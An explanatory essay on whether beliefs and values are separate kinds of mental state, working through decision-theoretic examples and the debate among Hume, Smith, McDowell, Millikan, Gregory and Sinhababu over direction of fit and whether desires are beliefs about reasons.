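# Are beliefs and values separate kinds of mental state, and do they change in separate ways?

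## What are belief updates and value updates?

In philosophy and decision theory, a belief update is a change in how an agent (anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person) takes the world to be, and a value update is a change in what the agent cares about. Everyday explanations of behaviour draw on both beliefs and values. Someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. If she stops minding the wet, she may leave it at home even if she still expects rain. Decision theorists have formalised this pattern as a theory of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard view is that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what she chooses, though some dispute it.

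Philosophers disagree about how separate beliefs and values are. Some think a person's beliefs can change completely while her deepest values stay the same. Others think values are a kind of belief, or that the two are so closely connected that neither changes without the other. The disagreement is hard to follow without a few definitions, because words like "want" and "value" have several meanings.

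### Beliefs, desires and the numbers attached to them

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be true. People can believe something without actively reflecting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the examples of believing that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Beliefs also vary in strength. A credence is a belief held to a degree, written as a probability between 0 (certain that it is false) and 1 (certain that it is true). If a walker's credence in rain is 0.2, their credence in a dry day has to be 0.8.

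The standard rule for changing credences is conditioning. When an agent learns some fact E, her new credence in any claim A should equal her old credence in A given E:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | E) = P_old(A and E) / P_old(E)

In effect the agent crosses out every possibility in which E is false and scales up the rest until they add to 1 again. (The psychologist's "conditioning", in which an animal learns from rewards and shocks, is a different thing.)

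Desire is harder to define. According to the most widely held theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. This theory defines desire partly in terms of belief. For example, someone who wants a mango goes to the fridge or to the shop depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to attention, to a certain kind of learning, or to the thought that the thing is good.

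Some desires depend on beliefs in a stronger way. If I want a hammer only because I want to hang a picture and believe a hammer will help, the hammer has instrumental value for me. If I would want my headache to stop even if nothing else came of it, freedom from the headache has final value for me. Many things have both kinds of value. A father may want his child to do well both for the child's own sake and because he sleeps badly when the child is unhappy.

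Utility is the number decision theorists use to measure how much an agent values a fully specified outcome. It covers anything that moves the agent, not just self-interest or pleasure, which is what older writers meant by the word. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, lists bodily cravings, moral commitments, and overwhelming terror or love among its sources. An outcome is fully specified when its description settles everything the agent cares about. Otherwise, its utility would depend partly on a guess about whatever the description left open.

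### A walker and the weather

Suppose a walker is choosing between a hike and a museum visit. A dry hike has utility 10, a wet hike 0, and the museum 6 whatever the weather. The walker cares about nothing else.

To compare the options, the walker takes each outcome's utility, multiplies it by the credence in the state of the world that would produce it, and adds up the results. The sum is the option's expected utility:

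EU(A) = P(s₁) × U(o₁) + … + P(sₙ) × U(oₙ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the possible states (dry, wet) and o₁ to oₙ are the outcomes of option A in those states. With a 20% chance of rain, the hike comes to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is more than the museum.

Then the walker hears a forecast of rain. The forecasters predict rain on 90% of the mornings that turn out wet and on 15% of those that turn out dry. Out of 100 mornings like this one, 20 will be wet, and 18 of those will have a forecast of rain. The other 80 will be dry, and 12 of those will have one too. So 18 of the 30 mornings with a forecast of rain are wet, and conditioning raises the walker's credence in rain from 20% to 60%. The hike is now worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so the museum is the better choice.

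| | Utility if dry | Utility if wet | Expected utility at 20% rain | Expected utility at 60% rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hike | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Museum | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The walker wanted to hike and now wants to go to the museum. Yet the two columns of utilities are the same as before.

A second formula extends this from options to any claim whatever. The desirability of a proposition A is the average utility of the ways A could be true, weighted by how probable each is given that A is true:

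V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × U(w), summed over all worlds w

A "world" here is a complete way things could be, or at least one complete enough to settle everything the agent cares about. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out the underlying rule in the 1960s. Schwarz explains that the weights are probabilities *given A* because plain probabilities would give every unlikely proposition a score close to zero, even though winning the lottery is no less desirable for being unlikely. The walker's decision to hike doesn't affect the weather, so desirability and expected utility agree in this case.

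If the agent conditions on E and her utilities stay fixed, the new desirability of A is the old desirability of "A and E". Before hearing any forecast, the walker would already have put "I hike on a morning with a forecast of rain" at 4. After the walker hears that rain is forecast, the desirability of "I hike" is therefore 4.

A value update would change the utilities instead. Suppose the walker comes to enjoy the smell and quiet of wet woods for their own sake, and the utility of a wet hike rises from 0 to 5. With a 60% chance of rain, the hike's expected utility is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, so hiking is again the best option even though the odds haven't changed.

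Not every change in the numbers counts as a value update. Utilities, much like temperatures, have no natural zero or unit, so only the relative distances between them matter. A utility of 6 for the museum means that the walker would find it exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of a dry hike and a 40% chance of a wet one. Doubling all three utilities and adding 3 preserves that comparison and every other one, so it doesn't change what the walker values.

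### Three questions about the walker

The kind question is whether beliefs and values are the same kind of mental state. For example, are the walker's 60% credence in rain and preference for a dry hike over the museum the same kind of state? The arithmetic uses credences and utilities differently, but that doesn't settle the question, because the utility of 10 for a dry hike could be a record of how good the walker *believes* a dry hike to be.

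The parts question is whether an agent has one part that holds its beliefs and another that holds its values. In the walker's case, it is whether one component stores the odds of rain and another stores the 10, the 0 and the 6. The two functions in expected utility theory's formula need not correspond to two parts of a mind, although the theory encourages people to think they do. The online dialogue *'Theories of Values' and 'Theories of Agents'* describes the theory as treating a rational agent as made up of two such parts. Similarly, philosophers sometimes talk of a "belief box" in which a person keeps her beliefs, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody assumes there is a literal box in the head.

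The update question is whether a change of belief also changes what the agent values for its own sake. In the example, the 10, the 0 and the 6 are stipulated to stay the same after the forecast, but a real walker who hears that the hike is probably off might start to care a little less about hiking.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone who says that beliefs and values are two kinds of state need not also say that there are two parts, or that one has no effect on the other. Two states of different kinds may always change together. For example, temperature and pressure are different properties of a gas, but in a sealed rigid tank, raising one always raises the other. States of the same kind may also change independently. If the walker's liking for dry hikes is a belief about what is good, it can stay the same when beliefs about the weather change, just as a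 belief about arithmetic can.

The parts question is also independent of the kind question. On some theories, a desire is a state of the whole organism, and a person has it because crediting her with it makes the best sense of her behaviour as a whole. Someone who holds such a theory can say that beliefs and desires are quite different kinds of state and deny that either has a separate location. And an agent whose values were all beliefs about the good might still store those beliefs separately from its other beliefs.

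### The two main positions

Dualists (the name here has nothing to do with the mind-body problem) hold that beliefs and values are distinct kinds of state. A belief represents how the world is and should change if it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire calls for the world to change. This difference is known as direction of fit. The view goes back to David Hume, who held that reason and evidence do not dictate our basic desires. Dualists usually add that beliefs and values change in different ways. In the formal model that Schwarz presents, any set of credences can be combined with any assignment of utilities to fully specified outcomes, and conditioning changes only the credences. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo compares how people tidy up their beliefs with how they tidy up their values, and finds the two processes very similar. In both, people look for simpler concepts, but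 they balance simplicity against fit with the data when revising beliefs, and against preserving their existing values when revising values.

The opponents of dualism fall into two groups. The first holds a one-kind view: values are a sort of belief, beliefs are a sort of value, or both are the same sort of state. The oldest version, perhaps held by Socrates, is that to want something is to think it good. Alex Gregory defends a recent, related view in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, that a desire to do something is a belief that one has reason to do it. The second group claims that beliefs and values are entangled, so that a change in one brings some change in the other. They need not decide whether beliefs and values are separate kinds. The forum essay *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* argues for entanglement from the way agents represent their goals. A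 person's goal of getting a nice job only makes sense within her picture of the world, which includes employers and salaries, and a worm with 302 neurons could not have that goal.

### Why the dispute concerns final values

The claim that every belief update shifts the agent's values is close to a truism if "values" includes instrumental values. Schwarz describes someone who wants an invitation to a party, stops wanting it when she hears that Bob will be there, and wants it again when she hears that there will be free beer. Her desire for the invitation changes twice, but her basic desires may have stayed the same.

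One can prove the thesis for desirabilities, which include everything an agent wants derivatively. If an agent is not indifferent between all the worlds she thinks possible, and she learns something that rules out at least one of them, then some world she has ruled out differs in utility from some world still open. The proposition that one of these two worlds is the real one used to have a desirability between the two utilities, and now it has the utility of the world still open. So at least one desirability has changed, however trivial the news. But it may be the desirability of a proposition nobody would ever think about, so the result need not trouble a dualist. If the walker learns that the capital of Peru is Lima and not Cusco, the proposition whose desirability changes may be "either I have a dry hike and the capital is Lima, or I have a wet hike and the capital is Cusco".

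The shifts can be much larger than this without changing final values. Another of Schwarz's imaginary agents cares about only two things, being free from pain and being admired. It assigns utility 5 to being pain-free and admired, 1 to being in pain and admired, 0 to being pain-free and not admired, and −5 to being in pain and not admired. If this agent became certain that people admire all sufferers and nobody else, being in pain would have desirability 1 and being free from pain would have desirability 0. The agent would then want to be in pain, even though it would still dislike pain for its own sake as much as before.

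So the dispute is about whether learning a fact can, or must, change an agent's final values, meaning the utilities of outcomes whose descriptions settle everything the agent cares about. A description can easily leave something out. Suppose the walker scored a wet hike at 0 partly from fear of catching a cold, and then read that rain doesn't cause colds. The score would go up because a belief about colds had changed, but this would look like a value update because the description "wet hike" doesn't specify whether the walker catches a cold. To show that a belief changed a final value, we have to rule out explanations like this, which is hard with real people because they seldom know everything they care about.

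Belief updates and value updates can be hard to tell apart, even in a dog. In the comments on Wei Dai's post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), one reader remarked that if a dog barks and is immediately jabbed with a hot poker, its value for barking changes. Another replied that the dog still values avoiding pain and has only come to believe that barking leads to pain. The first reader was talking about instrumental value and the second about final value, so they could both be right. A further reply raised the possibility that the jab only weakens the connections that lead to the neuron for barking. The dog would then bark less, but there might be no fact about whether the weaker connections were a new belief or a new value.

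## Why think beliefs and values are different kinds of state?

The classic argument for dualism starts from the question of what makes a person act. David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), set out to prove that reason alone never makes a person act.

Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. One traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and the other works out from experience what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts to find out how much it will take to pay a debt, so the arithmetic matters to him only for what he learns about causes and effects. And learning that one thing causes another gives someone a reason to act only if they already care about the cause or the effect.

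Hume infers that reason cannot hold back a passion (his word for a desire or emotion) either. Only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse, and reason cannot produce one. He concludes that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." He suggests that people think they feel reason and passion in conflict because some desires are calm. Kindness to children and the love of life usually disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for conclusions of reason.

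The weak point is the premise that reason deals only in causes and relations of ideas. An opponent could reject it by holding that reason can also discover that a thing is *good*, and that nobody could discover this and stay indifferent. Hume's second argument answers this opponent more directly. A passion, he writes, is an "original existence" with no "representative quality". Being angry no more refers to something else than being thirsty or being more than five feet tall does. Only what represents something can be true or false, so a passion can't be either, and it can't contradict reason. On this view, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

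This goes too far as a claim about desires. A desire for rain differs from a desire for sunshine in what it is about. Hume's later followers therefore kept his contrast but changed its basis. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) describe direction of fit as the most influential modern version of his claim. This version allows that desires, like beliefs, are about things.

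### The shopper and the detective

The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose "butter" is on both lists but the basket contains margarine. The shopper's mistake is in what he did, and he can fix it by going back for butter. Changing his list to "margarine" would be absurd. But the detective should make that change, because his mistake is in the list.

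The two lists may match word for word, so the difference between them is in what each man uses his list for. Similarly, a walker can believe that the day will stay dry and also want it to stay dry. The belief and the desire have the same content, so if they are different kinds of state, something other than their content must make them different.

Anscombe compared a record with an intention or an order, and other philosophers extended the contrast to beliefs and desires. Her story has two lists with different uses, but nothing in it rules out a single list that somebody uses both ways.

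### Smith's argument from goals

Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, turned the metaphor into an argument. He wanted to show that a motivating reason, meaning the state of mind that explains why someone acts, always consists of a desire for some end together with a belief that the action will bring that end about. The argument has three steps:

1. Having a motivating reason is, among other things, having a goal.
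2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit.
3. Being in a state that the world must fit is desiring.

If all three are true, every motivating reason includes a desire.

The first step rests on the idea that explaining an action by a motive means saying what the agent was trying to achieve. For the second, Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, appeals to direction of fit. A mismatch with the world gives me grounds for changing a belief but not for giving up a goal, so a belief is the wrong sort of state to be a goal.

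Most of the dispute is about the third step. Defining "desire" to cover every state that the world must fit, including cravings and moral commitments, makes the step true by definition but doesn't settle the interesting question of whether some beliefs are also desires.

"Must fit" is still a metaphor, and Smith explains it in terms of dispositions, meaning what each state tends to do in given circumstances. A belief that p tends to disappear when its holder has a perception that not-p, whereas a desire that p tends to survive that perception and disposes its holder to bring p about. Suppose someone believes that the kitchen is tidy and also wants it to be. When she walks in and sees a sink full of dishes, she stops believing at once that it is tidy, but she still wants it to be, so she starts washing up.

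Smith answers the kind question but doesn't address the parts question. On the update question, he leaves room for a dualist to accept that learning facts sometimes creates new desires, as long as the beliefs and the desires remain distinct states. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for example, defended roughly the principle that if someone wants a thing and I can help them get it, I ought to want to help. If reason requires this, a rational person who learned those two facts would come to have a desire that she hadn't derived from any earlier desire. Smith says that her beliefs would then explain the new desire without being her *motive* for it. He compares her to someone who infers q from p and "if p then q". The premises explain the new belief, but they aren't motives for holding it, as a wish is in wishful thinking.

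In one of Hume's own, less extreme examples, he longs for a fruit that he expects to taste excellent, and the longing stops as soon as someone convinces him that he is mistaken. He presumably still likes excellent tastes as much as before, so only an instrumental value, or something close to one, has changed.

Smith also disagrees with Hume about what can be wrong with a desire. Hume traced every fault in a desire to a fault in some belief behind it. That explains what is wrong when a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin and tonic, when it is really gin and petrol. But suppose a man wants to buy a Picasso, believes that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, and has no desire to buy it. His beliefs could all be true and well reasoned, and something has still gone wrong. Smith concludes that some norms for desires don't reduce to norms for beliefs. This is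 some further evidence that beliefs and desires are different kinds of state, but a philosopher who takes desires to be beliefs about reasons could reply that the man has failed to draw an inference.

### Knowing better and not being moved

Suppose a woman believes that it would be right to visit a friend in hospital, and she goes. An opponent of Michael Smith can say that this belief moved her without the help of a separate desire. Smith's main reply is that a person can keep a belief of this sort and lose the motivation to act on it. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he draws on Michael Stocker's remarks about depression, which, he says, can "leave someone's evaluative outlook intact while removing their motivations altogether". Severe exhaustion seems to have a similar effect. The woman might still believe as firmly as ever that she ought to visit her friend, yet feel no inclination to get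 up.

The argument applies to any evaluative belief. If someone could hold the belief without being motivated at all, then the belief and the motivation are two different things, because if they were the same thing, no one could have one without the other.

Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, objects that Smith asserts his key example without arguing for it. We observe only that depressed people *say* they still hold their moral beliefs. Bromwich cites clinical studies in which depressive episodes came with irrational thoughts and an unduly bleak view of oneself, one's surroundings and one's future. The illness may therefore have changed the beliefs as well as the motivation. This is a fair point about clinical depression, but it has less force against ordinary exhaustion, since a tired person can often explain clearly why the visit matters.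 The dualist also needs only a possible case for each belief, even if many real cases are less clear-cut.

A more serious problem seems to be that exhaustion can also stop people from acting on their desires. Someone too tired to fetch a glass of water may still badly want it. If a desire can survive without producing any action, a belief might also keep its power to motivate while tiredness blocks the effects. Bromwich makes a similar point about dispositions in general, noting that a glass can be fragile even if it doesn't break on a foamy surface. For the argument to work, the dualist needs to find someone who has lost the motivation itself, not just its usual effects. Some listless people do report feeling no motivation at all, as the dualist describes, but the dualist's opponents can read those reports as signs of very weak motivation or of a belief that has weakened.

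Smith thinks that a person who judges an act to be right is either moved to do it or practically irrational. He doesn't claim that evaluative beliefs and motivation normally occur separately. So even if his argument from depression succeeds, the link between them may still hold in most people most of the time. His cases also tell us little about what happens to someone's values when her beliefs change, because in them motivation disappears while evaluative beliefs stay the same.

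### Besires

The philosopher J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" for a single mental state with both directions of fit. A besire that it is right to help a stranger would be supposed to match the facts, as a belief is, and would also motivate the person who has it to help.

The idea is usually associated with John McDowell, who argued in the late 1970s that a virtuous person's view of a situation can be enough to move her to act. For example, a guest at a party might notice that nobody is talking to the shy newcomer, and go over. On McDowell's account, the way she sees the newcomer's situation is enough to explain why she goes over, so we needn't add a separate desire to be kind. If we say afterwards that she wanted to help, we are only saying that what she saw moved her.

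A second guest might notice the same thing and stay by the food. McDowell would say that this guest doesn't see the situation in quite the same way, perhaps because a wish to do something else has clouded the guest's view of it. He therefore rejects the first step of the separability argument, because he thinks a person who is wholly unmoved doesn't have the virtuous person's view.

Smith finds it incredible that a virtuous person could never lose her motivation while keeping her moral knowledge. He adds that a Humean can easily explain why virtuous people are so reliable, since having the right desires is part of being virtuous. Neither side can easily refute the other, even if they agree about everything the guests at the party did and said. McDowell can treat every unmoved observer as someone who hasn't properly seen the situation, and Smith can attribute a desire to everyone who acts.

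There is nothing incoherent in a state that should fit the world with respect to one proposition and disposes its holder to change the world with respect to another. In 1987 Smith called a state with both directions of fit "plain incoherent", because if its holder perceived that not-p, the state would have to tend both to vanish and to persist. But this follows only if the two directions concern the same proposition. Bromwich gives the example of the belief that adultery is wrong. Its holder should give it up if she finds decisive reason to think it false, but it disposes her to be faithful and to condemn adulterers, not to make adultery wrong.

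Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contain the same reply, with racism as the example, and conclude that Smith is left with an appeal to Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't posit more kinds of thing than we need. On this argument, we should do without besires because ordinary beliefs and desires already explain what besires were meant to explain. This is a respectable argument but a much weaker one. It is also unclear which view is simpler, since the Humean needs fewer kinds of state, while McDowell needs fewer states to explain each virtuous act. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith from the same year as his paper, objected that his arguments would not settle the issue in the Humeans' favour. They have not settled it, although Smith still held in a 2024 retrospective that Hume was right about the nature of motivation.

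Bromwich argues that all beliefs motivate, including beliefs about turtles, in reply to the suspicion that besires are special pleading for morality. We would hardly say that Margot believes flatback turtles are endangered if she shook her head when a colleague told her so, was surprised to hear that any marine turtle was at risk, and didn't expect to read about it in an article on flatbacks. To believe something is partly to be disposed to act, think and feel as if it is true, and in this sense all beliefs are practical.

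A dualist can accept most of this. Bromwich has to add that Margot doesn't want to be dishonest, because a liar with the same belief might shake her head. So what a belief disposes someone to do seems to depend on what she wants. Bromwich also grants that a belief distinctively disposes a person to act as if its content is true, rather than to make it true. This looks very much like the difference Smith was trying to draw.

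### Can anyone say what direction of fit is?

Sobel and Copp attack the distinction itself, concentrating on the perception that is supposed to drive a belief out. If perceiving that not-p includes *believing* that not-p, Smith has used belief to explain what a belief is. In his 1994 book he avoids this by writing of "a perception with the content that not p", which someone could have while thinking it an illusion. But a perception like that need not create any tendency to give up the belief that p. A driver who has often seen what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Specifying that the perception must count as evidence doesn't help, because the driver would have to take it as evidence, and that is another belief.

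They also give counterexamples for both beliefs and desires. Fred admits that the black clouds make it look like rain, but remains sure that it won't rain. Jim won't let any appearance shake his conviction that 2 + 2 = 4. By Smith's test, these beliefs look more like desires. Sue roots for the 49ers, an American football team, but only while they are winning. When she sees that they are losing, her desire that they win disappears, which is what Smith's account says should happen to beliefs. The example works even if all she really wants is to root for the winners, because to satisfy that desire she has to form a desire that a particular team win, and this second desire is the one that keeps disappearing.

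In *Direction of Fit* (1992), Lloyd Humberstone had raised a worry about the perception in Smith's formula. He didn't regard it as a problem of circularity, because he didn't think Smith was trying to define belief. He instead locates the difference between belief and desire in a person's background intentions. Roughly, someone who believes that p intends not to believe it if p is false, while someone who desires that p intends that p be true, given that she desires it. This deals with Fred, who presumably doesn't intend to go on believing the day will be dry if it is going to rain. But small children and animals seem to have beliefs and desires without having any intentions about them. The proposal also explains desire in terms of intention, which is itself a state that the world must fit.

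The dualist can respond in two ways. The modest one is to say that Smith described a rough tendency, and only one of several differences between beliefs and desires. A functionalist, who identifies mental states by what they do, can define perception, belief and desire together by their places in the whole system, much as one explains "buyer", "seller" and "price" together. The circle is then harmless, but direction of fit no longer explains the difference between beliefs and desires by itself, and becomes a label for part of it. Sobel and Copp, who reject the direction-of-fit explanation but remain dualists, would accept something like this. They suspect that direction of fit is only a metaphor, but they think a plausible functionalism would still separate beliefs from desires by broad differences in their roles, for example in inference.

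The more ambitious response is to define the difference by what the states *ought* to do, or what they give us reason to do. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (Gregory 2012) argues that Smith's and Humberstone's accounts run into similar trouble and that we should understand the difference in normative terms. On this account, as presented in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* (Paar 2025), a desire that p is a state that gives its holder a subjective reason (roughly, a reason from their own point of view) to make p true if p is false. This handles the awkward cases well. Sue's desire may soon fade, but while it lasts, it gives her a reason to cheer her team on. Fred's stubborn belief in a dry day gives him no reason to disperse the clouds.

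Sobel and Copp had already objected that Nick Zangwill's earlier normative account gets the order of explanation backwards. If murder is wrong and some other killings are not, some non-moral difference between them must explain why. In the same way, if beliefs should track the world and desires needn't, this must be because they already differ in some non-normative way. A defender of the normative account could reply that some norms help to make a thing what it is, as the rules of chess do for a bishop. This reply depends on whether mental states resemble chess pieces in this respect, which is a large question in its own right.

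However that argument is resolved, the normative account gives dualism uncertain support. Gregory also holds that a desire to do something is a belief that one has reason to do it. A person's belief that she has reason to visit a friend should match the facts about her reasons, but it also seems to give her a subjective reason to visit. If so, desires could have the direction of fit that dualists say they have and still be beliefs.

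### Signals that describe and direct at once

The besire discussed so far is a philosopher's invention, but Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that states with two directions of fit are common in nature and older than beliefs and desires. She names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

Millikan's simplest example is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it is directive, like a shopping list. But it only works properly if there is food there, so it is also descriptive, like the detective's record. We could translate it either as "here's food now" or as "come here now and eat". The chicks presumably run in response to the call without first forming a belief about where the food is, consulting their desire to eat, and working out what to do. Millikan thinks the dance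 a honeybee uses to show other bees where to find nectar probably works in the same way.

Millikan insists that such a signal is more primitive than a belief and a desire joined together. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and a pure goal only by combining it with information, so it needs some capacity for practical inference before it can use either. She expects that beliefs and desires evolved later, as specialised descendants of signals that both described the world and set a goal.

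Dualists can welcome this. If evolution produced beliefs and desires by dividing an older, undivided state, then they are different kinds of state in creatures that have them, as Millikan herself says. Her example of the hen's call counts only against the claim that *every* representation has exactly one direction of fit, and a dualist about human beliefs and values doesn't need that claim. Ward (2026) has a stricter account of directive states, on which such a state must help bring about an outcome under varying conditions and its contribution must be separable from any particular behaviour. A call whose only job is to make chicks run towards it might not qualify.

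Millikan explains what a representation is about by its biological function. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that once theories of this type allow simple signals to be both descriptive and directive, they imply that all representations are both, including human beliefs and desires. A dualist who accepted such a theory would need another way to distinguish beliefs from desires. But Artiga's result could equally be a reason to doubt the theory.

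Millikan suggests that humans have these states too, and that intentions are among them. If I intend to take the early train, my intention directs what I do tomorrow, and I also rely on it as a description of tomorrow when I plan the rest of my day. The two contents coincide here, which Smith called incoherent, but the combination seems workable. Nothing I perceive tonight shows that I won't take the train, so the two roles don't yet conflict, and if I learn that the train isn't running, I give up the plan and the prediction together. A dualist can accept all this, because an intention is not a value. I chose the early train because of what I wanted and what I believed, and those may still be separate kinds of state.

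Millikan's suggestion about social norms comes closer to what people care about for its own sake. When a parent says, "We don't eat peas with our fingers," the child learns what people do and what to do at the same time. Millikan thinks people absorb much of their sense of how a teacher or a guest behaves in this combined form, and take it to be simply how things are. If she is right, some human values begin as neither a belief nor a desire. But she also thinks people have more sophisticated ways of thinking that let them separate the description from the instruction. The child may grow up still believing that people eat peas with a fork, but no longer caring whether anyone does.

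## Could a desire be a belief that something is good?

If a single mental state can both be judged by whether it fits the facts and move a person to act, a desire might just be a belief about a particular subject. Alex Gregory's book *Desire as Belief* (2021) is the fullest defence of this idea. As Gregory (2022) summarises it, to desire P is "to believe you have normative reason to bring about P".

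A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. It need not be a moral fact. If a novel will be fun, for example, that is a reason to read it. The belief also has to be about one's own reasons. Believing that a friend has reason to phone his mother doesn't amount to wanting anything. According to a review of *Desire as Belief* in the journal *Mind*, Gregory models desire on disbelief. To disbelieve that the shop is open is just to believe that it isn't, so there seems to be no need to treat disbelief as a separate kind of attitude.

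### Three arguments for the view

Gregory's first argument combines two claims that often seem to conflict: the Humean claim that only desires, guided by beliefs about means, move people to act, and the claim that people sometimes do things because they think they have good reason to. If both are true, these beliefs about reasons must be desires. Gregory (2017), in *Are All Normative Judgments Desire-Like?*, compares this to inferring that water is H2O from the facts that only water can quench thirst and that H2O can quench thirst.

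The argument requires only that such beliefs *can* motivate, so it isn't refuted by listless people who believe they have reason to act but don't act. But it shows at most that some beliefs are desires, and Gregory needs to show that all desires are beliefs. The first premise is also open to challenge. The *Mind* reviewer imagines Kunal, who is exhausted and says he doesn't much want to help at the soup kitchen, but goes because he thinks he has most reason to. Gregory would point out that "I don't want to" often means "I want not to", which is compatible with also wanting to. Yet Kunal could admit to a weak desire to help and still insist that his judgement, rather than that desire, made him go. Calling the judgement a desire too would save the premise only by making it true by definition.

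The second argument is that treating desires as beliefs explains how they can make actions rational. A man who keeps betting on horses looks irrational until he explains that he wants to find out how bookmakers treat regular customers. Gregory argues in *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?* (2018) that the usual Humean account can't explain why wanting something makes it rational to pursue it. If a desire is only a disposition to act, acting on it should be no more rational than squinting in bright light. If a desire is a belief about reasons, acting on it is rational because it is rational to do what you believe you have reason to do.

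The same argument counts against a related theory, that desires are *appearances* of the good. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal. Someone who has measured them would be foolish to bet on the one that looks longer, so what it is rational to do seems to depend on beliefs and not on appearances. A Humean can reply that being rational just means serving one's desires, and that there is no deeper explanation. This is less satisfying than Gregory's explanation, though his also rests on a principle he doesn't explain further, that people should live up to their own judgements.

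Third, desires respond to evidence. If someone offers you a spare ticket to China, you work out whether you want it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory recalls a trailer that made *The King's Speech* look excruciatingly dull. He wanted to see the film anyway, because friends and critics had told him it was fantastic.

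A Humean would expect all of this of instrumental desires. Gregory presumably already liked good films. To support his view, he needs cases in which reasoning changes what someone wants for its own sake. The book's example is health. Many people want to be healthy, but it isn't settled whether they want this for itself or for what it lets them do. Reasoning can settle the matter, and Gregory concludes that reasoning can modify desires of every type. That conclusion seems hasty, because reasoning that can settle an unsettled desire might still be unable to overturn a settled one.

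### A change of career, described twice

Suppose Nadia designs promotions for an online betting company. She enjoys the work and it pays well. Then a colleague shows her that most of the profit comes from a small group of customers who are losing their savings, and that her promotions keep bringing them back. She is horrified. After thinking it over for some weeks, she resigns and trains as a maths teacher.

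Neil Sinhababu gives the most detailed Humean account of such cases. Like Michael Smith, he holds that every action needs a desire as well as a belief, but he adds that reasoning can produce a new desire only if an older desire is among its premises. So Nadia must already have had an aversion to people coming to harm. She learned from the figures that her job was harming people and that leaving would end her part in it. The aversion and this belief together produced a desire to leave, which was stronger than her desires for the salary and her colleagues' company.

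But why credit her with the aversion if she had never thought about those customers? Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, answers this question about a similar case from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Roberta, a sheltered student, sees a film about the suffering of textile workers and starts handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thought that her awareness of the suffering could explain this without any earlier desire. Sinhababu replies that her shock and dismay are evidence that she already had one, because people feel displeasure when they learn that something they are averse to is happening. He says the aversion had been dormant, like his own desire that his mother come to no harm, which he rarely thinks about because she lives somewhere safe. He also imagines Pinkerton, a mild sadist who dislikes working-class people. Pinkerton sees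 the same film, takes in the same facts, and looks for a summer job with the company's anti-union thugs.

Gregory would describe Nadia differently. Before she saw the figures, she believed, though she seldom thought about it, that she had reason not to help ruin people, and that belief was her desire not to help ruin them. When she learned what her job involved, she inferred that she had reason to leave, and in concluding this she came to want to leave. She also believed that the salary and her colleagues were reasons to stay, but she judged them weaker and resigned.

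Both descriptions have the same steps in the same order, but Gregory's has a belief about a reason where the Humean's has an aversion. We couldn't tell from anything Nadia did or said which of them was right. Her final values also stay the same in both, because even on Gregory's account she believed she had reason not to ruin people before the news and still believed it afterward.

The accounts do differ if Nadia starts out indifferent to strangers. Suppose a friend argues with her until she accepts that the fact that an act would ruin a stranger is in itself a reason not to do it. For Gregory, accepting this is acquiring a new desire, so the argument has given her a new final value. For Sinhababu, she has only acquired a belief, and it won't move her to leave her job unless she already has a desire it can combine with, such as a desire to do whatever she has reason to do. In Smith's looser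 Humean theory, the belief produces a new and separate desire. Sinhababu complains in his *Précis of Humean Nature* (2018) that this would make the passions the slaves of reason.

Nadia's horror gives the Humean some support. Sinhababu argues that desires characteristically make good news pleasant and bad news unpleasant, and draw attention to whatever bears on the thing wanted. These effects are stronger when the thing is vivid. Most beliefs don't have them. If we say that beliefs about duty or reasons do, he says, we only copy the properties of desire into belief and complicate the theory. This is a good objection to the view that desires and beliefs about reasons are two separate sources of motivation. It is weaker against Gregory, who posits only one source. But Gregory still needs to explain why beliefs about reasons should please and upset us when beliefs about geology mostly don't.

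One can also build a formal model of an agent whose desires are all beliefs. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) presents a logic in which each agent has a single store of explicit beliefs and no separate store of desires. The agent desires something if its store contains the belief that it implies "good for me", meaning that the agent gets a reward or feels pleasure. So an agent's desires needn't be stored separately from its beliefs, but a Humean could describe the same agent as having one built-in desire, for reward, and many beliefs about how to get it.

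### Cats and babies

Cats and babies want milk, but they don't seem to have beliefs about reasons. Gregory has two replies. We could say that a cat has a very limited understanding of what a reason is, just as it has a limited understanding of what milk is. Or we could say that cats have no desires, only drives that resemble them.

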